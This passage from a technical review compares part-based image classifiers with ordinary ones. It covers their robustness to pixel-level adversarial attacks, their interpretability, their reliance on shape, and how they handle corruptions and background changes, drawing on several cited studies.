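|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 80.0% | 5.4% | 66.3% | 23.1% |
| Whole-object labels for each pixel | 82.2% | 14.4% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| Part labels, no rules | 84.8% | 19.4% | 69.8% | 27.9% |
| Part labels and unweighted rules | 81.1% | 27.5% | 66.5% | 30.9% |
| Full ROCK | 80.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 31.3% |

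On PartImageNet, ROCK's accuracy under attack was 8.2 points higher than the ordinary classifier's. Labelling pixels instead of whole pictures added 1.8 points, dividing the object into parts added 3.0, the rules added 3.0 and their weights added 0.4. On Pascal-Part, the same four steps added 9.0, 5.0, 8.1 and 0.7 points. The first two steps, which change the labels, therefore account for about three fifths of the gain on both datasets. The rules' share is less certain, because the rules have no gradient and this may have weakened the attack.

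The rules also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. On PartImageNet, part labels alone raised this accuracy by 3.5 points over the ordinary classifier, but adding the rules removed almost all of that improvement. A designer who cares about unaltered pictures might prefer ROCK without its rules.

Part labels raised accuracy under attack here, unlike in Sitawarin and colleagues' ablation. The test may explain the difference, since these models had no adversarial training and faced very weak attacks. On Pascal-Part, the benefit was already gone at 2/255, where the version with part labels and no rules had 1.7% accuracy and the version with whole-object labels had 2.8%.

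After adversarial training, the full ROCK was still more robust than the ordinary classifier with almost the same backbone. With PGD training, ROCK had 11.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on PartImageNet at 8/255, and the classifier had 10.4%. With the strongest training method, the figures were 17.3% and 9.7%. Li and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with adversarial training, so the larger gap could come from the labels, the rules or a weakness in the attack.

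ROCK was also tested with fewer part labels. For 50 of the 125 classes in PartImageNet, only ten pictures per class kept their part labels. For the other pictures in those classes, the class name restricted the possible parts, much as the category filter does for MPM's pseudo-labels. ROCK trained on these pictures first with randomly assigned parts of the correct class, then with its own predictions.

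On the 50 classes, ResNet-50 had 25.1% accuracy under PGD at 0.5/255. ROCK had 36.2% with only ten labelled pictures for each of these classes and 43.2% with all its labels, so ten pictures per class were enough for about 60% of the gain. However, the other 75 classes kept all their labels, so the segmenter could also learn from them what heads and legs look like.

In another experiment, ROCK used no human part labels at all. An existing method divided the objects into regions by separating their shape from their appearance. It failed on many classes, including several kinds of snake, where some of the regions were not even on the animal. Li and colleagues inspected the results and kept 45 classes with reasonable regions:

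| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD at 0.5/255 | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| ROCK with automatic regions | 61.0% | 35.0% | 19.6% |
| ROCK with hand-drawn parts | 69.1% | 37.6% | 22.6% |

The automatic regions provided about three quarters of the gain under attack at 0.5/255, although they had no names and no person had chosen them. So most of this gain does not depend on a person knowing what the parts are. Clean accuracy was eight points lower than with hand-drawn parts and four points lower than ResNet-50's. As in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, better labels mattered more for clean images than for attacked ones. But the choice of 45 classes favours the automatic method, and a person still had to make it.

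### Why finer labels could prevent fragile features

In the feature-averaging theorem of Li, Pan and colleagues, a network trained only on class labels merges the features of each class into a fragile average, and finer labels prevent this. The data have k clusters, and each example is the pattern of its cluster plus noise:

x = μ_j + ξ

Each pattern μ_j has length √d, where d is the number of values in an example, and any two patterns are at right angles to each other. The noise ξ is random in every direction. Each cluster belongs to the positive or the negative class, and neither class has many times more clusters than the other.

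The network has one layer of trained neurons and a fixed output layer. When gradient descent trains it on the two class labels, the result is, up to a constant,

f(x) = ReLU( Σ₊ ⟨μ_j, x⟩ ) − ReLU( Σ₋ ⟨μ_j, x⟩ )

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ⟨μ_j, x⟩ measures how strongly the pattern μ_j is present in x. The two sums run over the positive and the negative clusters.

Without noise, an example from a positive cluster has a score of d. Suppose an attacker subtracts 1/k of every positive pattern and adds 1/k of every negative one. Each of these k changes lowers the score by d/k, so together they bring it to zero, and any further change in the same direction makes the answer wrong. Because the patterns are at right angles, the total length of the attack is

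√( k × d/k² ) = √(d/k)

If the network recognises each cluster separately, as it learns to do from cluster labels, an attack has to be about √k times longer than one that defeats the averaging network, where k is the number of clusters. No classifier can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The simulation used 10 clusters and an input dimension d of 3,072. Each pattern has a length of about 55, as does the typical noise, but an attack of length about 18 is enough to bring the averaging network's score to zero. The averaging network becomes weaker as the number of clusters grows.

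The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as k¹⁰ and the number of examples at least as fast as k⁷. Taken literally, the first would require about ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. Li, Pan and colleagues note that the conditions may be stricter than necessary, and their simulation showed the effect in far fewer dimensions. The effect also appeared when the patterns had unequal lengths, when they were not quite at right angles, and when there were 50,000 examples instead of 1,000. But it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights, so the theorem may not describe networks that start with larger weights or learn in larger steps.

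They looked for the same effect in a real network by replacing the last layer of a trained ResNet-18 with a two-layer network like the one in the theorem. With the CIFAR-10 classes merged into two, the new neurons responded to averages of the original classes. With all ten labels, each group of neurons responded mainly to one class. In a test on handwritten digits, full networks trained to name the digit were more robust at telling odd from even than networks trained only on the labels "odd" and "even".

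Adversarial training can partly replace finer labels. On the simulated data, it also pushed the averaging network towards separate patterns, though less completely than cluster labels did, and the resulting network was slightly less robust. This might explain why part labels added so little to the adversarial accuracy of Sitawarin and colleagues' models, which were already adversarially trained. This is speculative, because their networks are much deeper and use a different kind of label.

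Li, Pan and colleagues consider the early results on part models consistent with their theory, but the ablation on PartImageNet fits it poorly. In the theorem, both networks are almost perfect on unaltered examples and finer labels improve only robustness, whereas part labels in the Downsampled model improved clean accuracy and left robustness unchanged. The theorem also measures an attack by its total length, while the part-model experiments limit the change to each pixel value.

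The 158 original categories of PartImageNet would be a closer real-world counterpart of the cluster labels. The dataset sorts them into the 11 groups that Sitawarin and colleagues used as classes. A ResNet-50 could learn the 158 categories and then combine its predictions into the 11 groups. ImageNet already supplies these category labels, so this would require no new annotation. Sitawarin and colleagues did not include this control, so their results cannot show how much of the gain from part labels a network could get from finer class labels alone.

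## How much spatial detail a readable classifier gives up

A short description, such as "the head is near the top and fills a tenth of the picture", is much easier to compare with the photograph than a full part map, which nobody checks pixel by pixel. But the description leaves out the head's outline, exact position and markings, and those details may be what distinguishes two classes. Even a perfect full-size part map leaves out markings such as stripes, because it shows only where the head is.

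### How many numbers reach the classifier

Suppose a segmenter can label 40 types of part as well as the background. How much of its output reaches the second stage depends on the design:

| Description of the picture | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full map | 41 × 224 × 224 | 2,057,216 |
| Map of 28 by 28 cells, as in ROCK | 41 × 28 × 28 | 32,144 |
| Map of 4 by 4 cells, as in Downsampled | 41 × 4 × 4 | 656 |
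| Five numbers per part, as in Bounding-Box | 40 × 5 | 200 |
| Map of a single cell | 41 × 1 × 1 | 41 |

The photograph has 150,528 values, so the full map is nearly 14 times as large. ROCK needs a fairly fine map because its rules depend on which parts touch. On a 4 by 4 grid, a bird's head, torso and feet would nearly always lie in the same or neighbouring cells, so almost every link would match.

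The shorter descriptions lose different details. Suppose one beak is 28 pixels long and 4 wide and another is 14 long and 8 wide, so both cover 112 pixels. If each lies inside a single cell of the 4 by 4 grid, the cell's average is 0.036 in both cases, and Downsampled doesn't distinguish their shapes. Bounding-Box does, because the horizontal spread is about 8 pixels for the long beak and 4 for the short one.

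Bounding-Box allows only one centre per part. If a bird has one foot at column 60 and the other at column 160, the centre is column 110, where there is no foot, and the spread is 50. A single strip 173 pixels wide would produce the same horizontal centre and spread.

### Changing the size of the map

Sitawarin and colleagues tested how much detail the second stage needs by training the Downsampled model with six sizes of map. All six models had PGD adversarial training on the 11 groups of PartImageNet, with equal weight on parts and classes. The attack was AutoAttack at 8/255:

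| Map size | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 83.9% | 39.9% |
| 2 × 2 | 84.0% | 39.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 83.9% | 39.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 83.0% | 39.5% |
| 32 × 32 | 83.0% | 38.7% |
| 128 × 128 | 84.3% | 40.0% |

The largest map gives the classifier 16,384 times as many numbers as the smallest, yet neither accuracy varies by more than 1.3 points. Accuracy also shows no trend with map size, since the largest map did best and the second largest did worst. About 4,000 pictures remained for validation and testing together, so a difference of 1.3 points amounts to at most about 50 pictures and could easily be due to chance.

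Most surprisingly, the single-cell model did exactly as well as the 4 by 4 model, even though it receives only the share of the picture that each part covers and no information about where the part is.

The single-cell model ignores position and lost no accuracy, which contradicts one of Sitawarin and colleagues' conclusions. Their Pixel variant, which also ignores position, was roughly one to two points less accurate than the others, and they took this as confirmation that spatial information matters.

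Part of Pixel's deficit comes from the choice of comparison. Across five weights for the part loss, Pixel's clean accuracy ranged from 83.0% to 84.5% and its adversarial accuracy from 37.8% to 39.7%. It is usually compared with the best Downsampled model, which the group selected after trying nine weights and which had 85.6% clean and 39.4% adversarial accuracy. The map-size test used only a weight of 0.5, at which Pixel had 83.1% clean and 37.8% adversarial accuracy, 0.8 and 2.1 points below the single-cell model.

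Neither model uses position, so the gap must have another cause, if it isn't chance. Pixel averages the segmenter's raw scores and counts every part equally. The single-cell model first converts the scores into shares, which limits the effect of extreme values, and then uses a small trained network that can learn to weight some parts more than others. For example, a little "fin" might be stronger evidence for a fish than a lot of "body".

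### Why 11 broad classes can hide a loss

The segmenter does most of the spatial reasoning before the map is shrunk to one cell, so these results don't show that position is useless for recognising objects. To label a patch as a bird's head, a deep network can use the torso below it and the outline around it. The class loss also trains the segmenter to produce labels that suit the second stage.

The part labels also nearly determine the class, since "bird head" and "fish head" are different labels. If most of the object's pixels have bird labels, the answer is "bird", wherever those pixels are. The second stage therefore needs little more than the number of pixels with each label. It might need more in close cases, but there are few of these because the 11 groups are as different as birds, fish and snakes.

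Sitawarin and colleagues did not run the harder test of separating classes that share the same part labels. PartImageNet has 158 original categories, and a designer could train a part model to name the category while keeping a single "bird head" label for all birds. Two species in the same pose would then have nearly the same correct part map. The second stage could separate them only by outline and proportions, which a coarse map removes, or by information in the scores that a person can't read.

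More classes alone would not be enough. ROCK had 125 classes, but each had its own part labels, and removing the rules about how parts fit together improved ROCK's accuracy on unaltered images.

A part model with class-specific labels can have a very short description with little loss of accuracy, but only because the segmenter has already done the difficult task of distinguishing the classes. A person can use the segmentation map to check that the region marked "sparrow head" is a head, but would have to look at the photograph to check that it belongs to a sparrow and not a finch.

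### Finer labels on ImageNet

Results on ImageNet's 1,000 classes suggest that detail matters in training. When Li and colleagues trained MPM with only the coarsest part labels, its adversarial accuracy at 4/255 was 36.9%, below the 38.1% without part labels. With labels at all three resolutions, it was 39.1%.

This may be because a single cell of the coarsest grid often contains pieces of several parts, so the network has to give one label to a region that is half beak and half sky. But resolution can't be the whole explanation, because MPM's accuracy at 4/255 was just as low with all three grids without the top-down connections. The fine labels helped only when the features on the fine grids were good enough to predict them.

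This experiment also differs from the map-size test because Li and colleagues changed the detail of the training labels, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues kept the labels detailed and reduced what the second stage received. MPM's final layer, like any ResNet-50's, uses 2,048 feature values averaged over the whole picture, so it discards position as thoroughly as the single-cell map does. An ordinary classifier's advantage is that its 2,048 values can describe texture, colour and much else that has no part name.

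The two-stage model on ImageNet is closer to a direct test of the bottleneck. Its second stage had to choose among 1,000 classes, including many similar dog breeds, from predicted parts alone. The full model did slightly better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both clean and attacked pictures, so the part map caused no visible loss even here, although the model was also more than twice as large. PartImageNet++ has more than three part labels for every class, so the part names again provided much of the information. Without a test that shrinks the map or has related classes share labels, we can't tell how much spatial detail the second stage used.

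There is also a way to keep the detail inside each part. For few-shot learning, in which a model has to learn a new class from one or a handful of pictures, Li and colleagues cut out the three largest parts of the object and enlarged each to the size of the full picture. Three small networks, p₁ to p₃, extract features from the enlarged parts c₁ to c₃, and the main network, g, extracts features from the whole picture x. The model combines them in a weighted sum:

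features = α₁ · p₁(c₁) + α₂ · p₂(c₂) + α₃ · p₃(c₃) + (1 − α₁ − α₂ − α₃) · g(x)

If the three weights were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the whole image would contribute the remaining 0.6. When the model chose among five classes after seeing one example of each, adding the parts raised accuracy from 73.8% to 74.7%. With five examples of each, accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.3%. Li and colleagues did not report results under adversarial attack.

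The weights make the model more interpretable only in a loose sense. The paper suggests that they show how much each part contributes, but they are the same for every picture, so they cannot explain a particular decision. The model also selects parts by area, so the largest part might be the torso in one picture and the head in another. The enlarged parts preserve texture, but a person can't see which features of the texture affected the decision.

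### Where a prototype explanation points

Unlike a prototype explanation, a part map labels every pixel. On PartImageNet, most of Sitawarin and colleagues' part models got more than 80% of these labels right on unaltered pictures and about 70% on attacked ones, though they sometimes missed small parts. The task is harder on PartImageNet++, which has 3,308 part labels. The segmentation networks that Li and colleagues compared on it scored between 28.2 and 32.0 out of 100 for average precision.

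A prototype network starts with much less spatial information. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) explains that the usual method enlarges a small grid of similarity scores to the size of the picture by smooth interpolation, then draws a box around the highest 5% of values. With a 7 by 7 grid, 49 scores become a heat map of 50,176 pixels. The smooth result looks as though the network had calculated a score for every pixel.

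Enlarging the grid also relies on each cell describing the matching area of the picture. In most of the prototype networks that Carmichael and colleagues reviewed, every cell depends on the entire picture. The smallest average receptive field (the area that can affect a cell) they found among the earlier networks was about 70% of the picture. A box around a bird's head may therefore leave out pixels that affected the score.

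Their own network, PixPNet, takes its features from an earlier layer, where each cell depends on a smaller area. An algorithm traces exactly which pixels can affect each cell, and the heat map marks that whole area. Where areas overlap, it uses the highest score. On photographs of 200 bird species, smaller areas came at a price:

| Network inside PixPNet | Average receptive field, earlier layer | Accuracy | Average receptive field, later layer | Accuracy |
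|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG16 | 15.7% | 76.4% | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 80.1% |

Taking features from the earlier layer lowered accuracy by about three points in each network. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much accuracy a classifier loses by keeping location precise, although some of the loss may come from having fewer layers. A version that used a later layer of another network reached 81.8%, but each of its cells again depended on the whole picture.

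To test which heat maps mark the right pixels, Carmichael and colleagues started from random noise and restored the real pixels in the order each heat map ranked them. A good heat map should recover the original similarity score with few pixels. For the earlier layer of VGG16, the new method needed 7% of the pixels and the usual enlargement needed 35.5%. For VGG19, the figures were 21.4% and 99.9%, so the enlarged map was almost useless for finding the pixels that mattered. The test suits the new method, because pixels outside a cell's receptive field can't affect its score. But the test also reflects the criticism of the enlarged map, which is that it often highlights pixels that had no effect.

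Part maps are still somewhat open to this objection. A segmenter also uses a wide area of the image to label each pixel, so a correct "head" label shows where the head is but not which pixels led the network to find it. However, a person can look at a part map and check whether the region labeled "head" is a head. A prototype's heat map is supposed to show what the network used, which a person can't check by looking.

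### Scores for consistency and stability

A prototype might match the head in one picture and the foot in the next. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured how often this happens on the same bird photographs, where people have marked the positions of 15 body parts. They centred a box of 72 by 72 pixels on each prototype's best match and noted which marked parts lay inside. A prototype counts as consistent if the same part, such as the head, is in the box in at least 80% of the test pictures of its species.

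Only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, depending on the network inside the model, compared with 56.5% to 72.0% for Huang and colleagues' improved model. The test is fairly lenient, because the box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel image and can contain the eye, beak and forehead at once.

Some of the inconsistency comes from how the match is drawn. In the VGG16 model with the larger receptive field, Carmichael and colleagues replaced the enlarged heat map with their own mapping, and consistency rose from 44.1% to 69.5% with no change to the model or its decisions. The new mapping did not help every network. In another, both mappings scored 56.4%.

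Huang and colleagues' stability score measures how often the box contains the same marked parts after random noise is added to the picture. ProtoPNet scored between 53.8% and 60.4%, so the set of parts changed in about 40% to 46% of pictures. The improved model scored between 63.5% and 72.1%. Huang and colleagues report that noise from a PGD attack gave results that agreed with these, but the scores given here are for random noise and are only weak evidence of how far a determined attacker could move the match.

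In these tests, a classifier could be readable without losing accuracy. With a ResNet-34 backbone, the improved model was 84.0% accurate, compared with 82.3% for an ordinary classifier and 79.2% for ProtoPNet. Prototype networks with more consistent prototypes were generally more accurate. A prototype that keeps matching the same part is probably a better basis for a decision as well as for an explanation.

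All of these measures are substitutes for testing what a person would understand. Elhadri and colleagues found that researchers do not agree on how to judge the explanations of prototype networks. Domain experts working on a real task would be the best judges, but few studies use them because of the cost and effort.

### What people make of the explanations

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked online workers about six prototype networks trained on birds, cars, and cats and dogs. The workers judged whether each prototype marked a relevant part of the object, then whether the prototype and the matching region of a new picture showed the same thing. In a third test, they saw the ten strongest matches for a picture and guessed which class the model had chosen:

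| Network | Prototype acceptable | Prototype and match alike | Model's choice guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The results in the middle column most undermine explanations of the form "this looks like that". Even for the best network, people thought the two regions were alike less than half the time.

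The high scores in the last column are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Each match was shown with a confidence and the number of the class it supported, so a worker could often find the answer by picking the class with the most support, without looking at the birds. The test also left out every picture for which the model's answer changed when it used only its ten strongest prototypes.

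On the bird photographs, ProtoPool's top ten prototypes gave the same decision as all 202 in only 12% of cases, and its top 100 did so in 39%. For such a model, a list of ten matches is easy to read but usually isn't enough to determine the answer.

Building a model with fewer prototypes doesn't solve the problem either. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on seven kinds of cats and dogs with one prototype per class. It was about 88% accurate, but the prototypes looked very different from the regions they matched. The model classifies a picture correctly if the picture is closer to the correct prototype than to the other six, even if a person would see no resemblance.

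Explanations can also make people too trusting. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods, including ProtoPNet and heat maps for ordinary networks, on nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations increased trust even when the model was wrong, and they did not differ enough between right and wrong answers for people to tell the two apart. Davoodi and colleagues object that the study asked for fine-grained ratings, which people may interpret differently, and showed matches as rectangles. In one of their examples, the heat map marks only the background, but the rectangle drawn around it includes part of the bird. Better drawings of the matches might have helped the participants, but they probably would not have removed the effect on trust.

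*DisParQ* (2026), a more recent study, describes a survey of 120 people who judged part concepts that models had learned without human labels. In some questions, participants judged whether the examples of a concept showed a consistent part. In others, they tried to find the concept among four marked regions of a new picture. On pictures from PartImageNet, they rated all three methods similarly low for consistency.

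These studies tested prototypes, heat maps and automatically learned concepts, not part maps with labels chosen by people. Their results might not apply to such maps, because a region labelled "head" is easier to judge than an unexplained resemblance between two patches. Sitawarin and colleagues inspected example pictures themselves but did not test their part maps on users.

Attacked pictures would be a demanding test for users, because the outlines often stay correct while the part names change. A person who glanced at the coloured regions could easily miss the error. A useful study would mix attacked and unaltered pictures, show some participants the photograph with the model's answer and others the part map as well, and count both missed errors and false alarms. It would need classes that participants can't name themselves, because otherwise they could spot a wrong answer without the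 part map.

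## Whether part models rely on shape, and how they handle other image changes

Designers of part models often attribute the robustness gains to shape. They reason that learning parts should teach a network to use outlines and arrangement instead of surface texture, and that shape should be harder to attack. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range can add a faint false pattern to an animal's coat but cannot move its legs.

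Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that shape accounts for the extra robustness of their part models, because the attacks in their examples mostly changed the predicted part labels and left the outlines in place. But an intact outline helps keep the predicted class correct only if the second stage relies on it, and the second stage hardly needs the outline if it receives the label "fish head". The group also did not report how often the attacks left outlines intact.

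Most other evidence about shape comes from tests without an attacker. Researchers alter the images in the same way for every model and don't search for the change that would do the most harm, so a good score is not evidence of adversarial robustness.

### Restyled pictures and conflicting cues

One way to test for shape is to remove the familiar textures. Style transfer repaints a photograph with the texture of a painting but keeps the outlines. Sitawarin and colleagues restyled pictures from the 11 groups of PartImageNet and built two more tests. In one, they placed objects on backgrounds from other classes. In the other, they applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. They trained each model ten times without adversarial training:

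| Model | Restyled pictures | Swapped backgrounds | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.6% | 58.6% | 82.3% |
| Downsampled | 44.7% | 65.1% | 85.5% |
| Bounding-Box | 45.7% | 65.1% | 85.8% |

The part models scored three to seven points higher on all three tests. They were also about one point more accurate on ordinary images, which could explain only a small part of the gain.

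However, each row's three scores don't all come from the same version of the model, because the researchers used the training settings that worked best for each test. The Bounding-Box version that scored 45.7% on restyled pictures scored only 82.0% on corrupted ones, slightly below ResNet-50. The version that scored 85.8% on corrupted pictures scored 44.4% on restyled ones. The two versions handled the loss of familiar textures about equally well but differed by almost four points under corruption, so something other than shape must explain much of the gain on corrupted pictures.

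Another test uses images whose shape and texture come from different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the fraction of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, report an average shape bias of 0.96 for people and 0.21 for a standard ResNet-50.

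Li and colleagues gave ROCK a simplified version of this test. They restyled pictures of people with the texture of dogs and let each model choose only between "person" and "dog". ROCK chose "person", the answer that matches the shape, for 45.9% of the pictures, compared with 22.8% for ResNet-50, so it still followed texture more than half the time. Across five such pairs of classes, ROCK also relied more on shape than three ordinary networks did. The test can't separate the effect of the part labels from that of ROCK's rules about which parts touch, which depend on arrangement and ignore texture.

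The effect was much smaller on the full ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that part labels raised accuracy on restyled pictures from 6.9% to 7.4% without adversarial training, and from 12.5% to 12.6% with it. On black-and-white sketches, part labels made almost no difference without adversarial training (25.8% and 25.7%) but raised accuracy from 25.1% to 26.4% with it.

In the MPM study, adversarial training itself nearly doubled accuracy on restyled ImageNet pictures, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that it did not improve their models' scores on restyled pictures, swapped backgrounds or corruptions. Those scores mostly rose and fell with clean accuracy, although the part models scored higher than ResNet-50 at almost every level of clean accuracy. The difference may come from the attack budget in training, which was 8/255 for Sitawarin and colleagues and 4/255 for MPM. A larger budget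 usually lowers clean accuracy more, and that loss could have cancelled out any benefit from a greater reliance on shape.

### Comparing mistakes with people's

If part labels make a network see more as people do, it should also make more of the same mistakes. Li and colleagues tested MPM on distorted pictures for which earlier researchers had recorded people's answers. Their main measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

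error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person and the model count as agreeing on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right on 80% of the pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, the error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree.

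The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.195. Part labels alone raised this to 0.204, adversarial training alone to 0.252, and both together to 0.261. Adversarial training raised the score about six times as much as part labels did. Because the gain from part labels is small and MPM doesn't reason from a part map when it classifies a picture, Li and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they take the results as support for the idea that part-based reasoning reflects principles of human vision.

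### Whether shape bias brings robustness

The belief that relying on shape makes a network more robust goes back to a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They trained a network on restyled ImageNet pictures and found that it relied more on shape and was more robust to most kinds of image changes. But the training had changed more than the network's shape bias, so the bias might not have caused the improvement.

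Gavrikov and Keuper tested the link between shape bias and robustness on 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Earlier studies had often compared different architectures, which can affect both. Some of the 48 networks were trained adversarially at various budgets, some were trained on altered pictures, and some learned features without class labels before learning the classes. They measured each network's shape bias, then its accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and restyled pictures and under a PGD attack.

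Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack was highest at a shape bias of about 0.5 and lower on either side. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy under attack. A network trained on restyled images had a shape bias of 0.81, but the most robust networks were all adversarially trained. Across all 48 networks, those with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images.

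A network can thus rely heavily on shape and still be easy to attack. The study doesn't prove that shape plays no role, because the adversarially trained networks were trained in nearly the same way except for the kind and strength of attack. Adversarial training might increase both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other.

In the same experiments, attacks on ImageNet classifiers mostly changed fine detail, and only networks that made almost no use of fine detail reached the highest accuracy under attack. Another possible explanation, then, is that part labels make a network depend less on fine detail, whether or not it learns the object's overall shape. Nobody appears to have tested this on part models.

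Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, studied pictures altered without an attacker. Using 100 ImageNet classes, they trained one ResNet-50 for each of 39 ways of altering the training pictures, such as rotating or darkening them. They then tested the networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. Five sets had changes in style, such as objects reduced to silhouettes, and twelve had digital damage, such as noise or blur.

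As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the style sets and fell on the noise sets. The rise on the style sets is partly built in, because one of the five sets was also used to measure shape bias. Darkening the training pictures improved overall accuracy on the altered pictures more than any other change, probably because most ImageNet photographs have similar lighting. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for robustness directly instead of trying to increase shape bias.

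Neither 2024 study included part models, so part labels could still improve robustness through shape in a way not seen in the networks tested. But a higher shape bias in a part model is not enough to explain its robustness.

### Noise, blur and weather

Part models have a fairly consistent but modest advantage on corrupted images. Sitawarin and colleagues' two models beat ResNet-50 on all 15 kinds of corruption, by about five points for snow and frost but only about two for random noise.

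ROCK averaged 40.4% accuracy on corrupted PartImageNet images, and ResNet-50 averaged 35.8%. About half of that lead came from the backbone, since an ordinary classifier with almost the same backbone as ROCK reached 38.2%. ROCK was less accurate than ResNet-50 on images with motion blur or zoom blur. These blurs smear the object in particular directions, which may make it harder to tell which parts touch.

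With the strongest form of adversarial training, ROCK's average fell to 30.6% and its lead over ResNet-50 shrank to 1.5 points. ROCK's accuracy in fog fell from 32.7% to 3.1%, so adversarial training can make a model much worse at handling ordinary weather, even when the model is trained with part labels.

On ImageNet, MPM with adversarial training averaged 36.4% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 34.9% for the same network without part labels. It was slightly better on each of the 15 types of corruption.

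### When the background changes the label

The 6.5-point gain on swapped backgrounds was the largest that Sitawarin and colleagues found in these tests. Deleting the background map before the second stage changed accuracy only from 65.1% to 64.2%, which is within the margin of error. This result gives little support to a natural explanation for the gain, that the part map separates the object from its background and so lets the classifier ignore the background.

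The background can still affect the remaining maps. For example, water behind a bird may change the label that the segmenter gives the bird's head.

In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in segmenters that outline whole objects. They placed land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds, and trained segmenters to outline the birds and name their type. One training set, like the test set, had equal numbers of all four combinations. In the other training set, 95% of the birds had the matching background.

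| Pixels on the bird | Balanced training | Training with 95% matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type | 91.6% | 83.4% |
| Wrong type of bird | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Mistaken for background | 2.6% | 4.0% |

These figures are for a segmenter built on a ResNet-50. The biased training set more than doubled the share of pixels labeled as the wrong type of bird, while the share mistaken for background rose by only 1.4 percentage points. The segmenter sometimes labeled parts of the same bird as different types. Three other training methods, including one that altered the backgrounds, reduced the wrong-type share only to 11.7%.

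These errors resemble those that Sitawarin and colleagues saw under adversarial attack, where the outline was roughly right but the label was wrong. Here, an unfamiliar combination of bird and background was enough to cause them. A correct outline is therefore weak evidence that a segmenter has recognised the object.

Achara and colleagues also propose a warning score that needs no correct labels. If the segmenter gives one type a probability p at a pixel, and the other type the rest, the pixel's score is

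r = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

A pixel split evenly between the types scores 0.69, while one with a 99% probability for one type scores 0.06. The picture's score is the average over the object's pixels. Wrong names were concentrated in the tenth of pictures with the highest scores. A part model could give a similar warning when "bird head" and "fish head" have nearly equal probabilities, but an attacker could try to evade it by making the segmenter confident in the wrong name.

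### Hiding the background from the classifier

A stricter solution is to hide the background from the network that names the object. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model called iFAM. A vision transformer divides a picture into small patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them, so if a mask removes the background only after these exchanges, the object's patches already contain information about their surroundings.

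iFAM uses two transformers. The first sees the whole picture and divides it into background and a chosen number of parts. It has no part labels. An earlier method called PDiscoFormer discovers the parts from class labels, with extra training terms that favour coherent and distinct regions. The parts are shared across classes, so the same part might mark the head of every bird. iFAM then merges all the parts into one mask that either keeps or hides each patch.

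The second transformer sees only the patches that the mask keeps. In every layer, it adds a number M to the score that determines how much patch i draws on patch j:

M(i, j) = −∞ if the mask hides either patch, and 0 otherwise

The softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of exactly zero, so a hidden patch can't pass on any information. A keep-or-hide decision has no useful gradient, so training uses the hard mask for the prediction and a soft version of it for the gradient. The first transformer can then learn from the classification error which patches to keep.

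Aniraj and colleagues tested versions of iFAM on bird photographs and on pictures of cats and dogs. The bird test with swapped backgrounds used the same 200 species as CUB. In the training pictures of the other test, dogs mostly appeared outdoors and cats indoors, while all the test pictures were indoors:

| Version | Birds, usual backgrounds | Birds, swapped backgrounds | Cats and dogs, hardest group |
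|---|---|---|---|
| Full iFAM with four parts | 90.1% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Soft mask | 90.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| One region, without the part-shaping terms | 90.3% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No second transformer | 89.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |

Adding the second transformer raised accuracy by 10 points on birds with swapped backgrounds and by 13 on the hardest group of cats and dogs. Making the mask strictly hard raised it much less. The part-shaping terms and the use of several parts also helped, even though the second transformer never receives the part names. Aniraj and colleagues used a single foreground region for an ImageNet test with nine broad classes, which have few parts in common. Replacing a matching background with a random one lowered iFAM's accuracy by 2.4 points and that of an ordinary transformer of the same size by 6.0.

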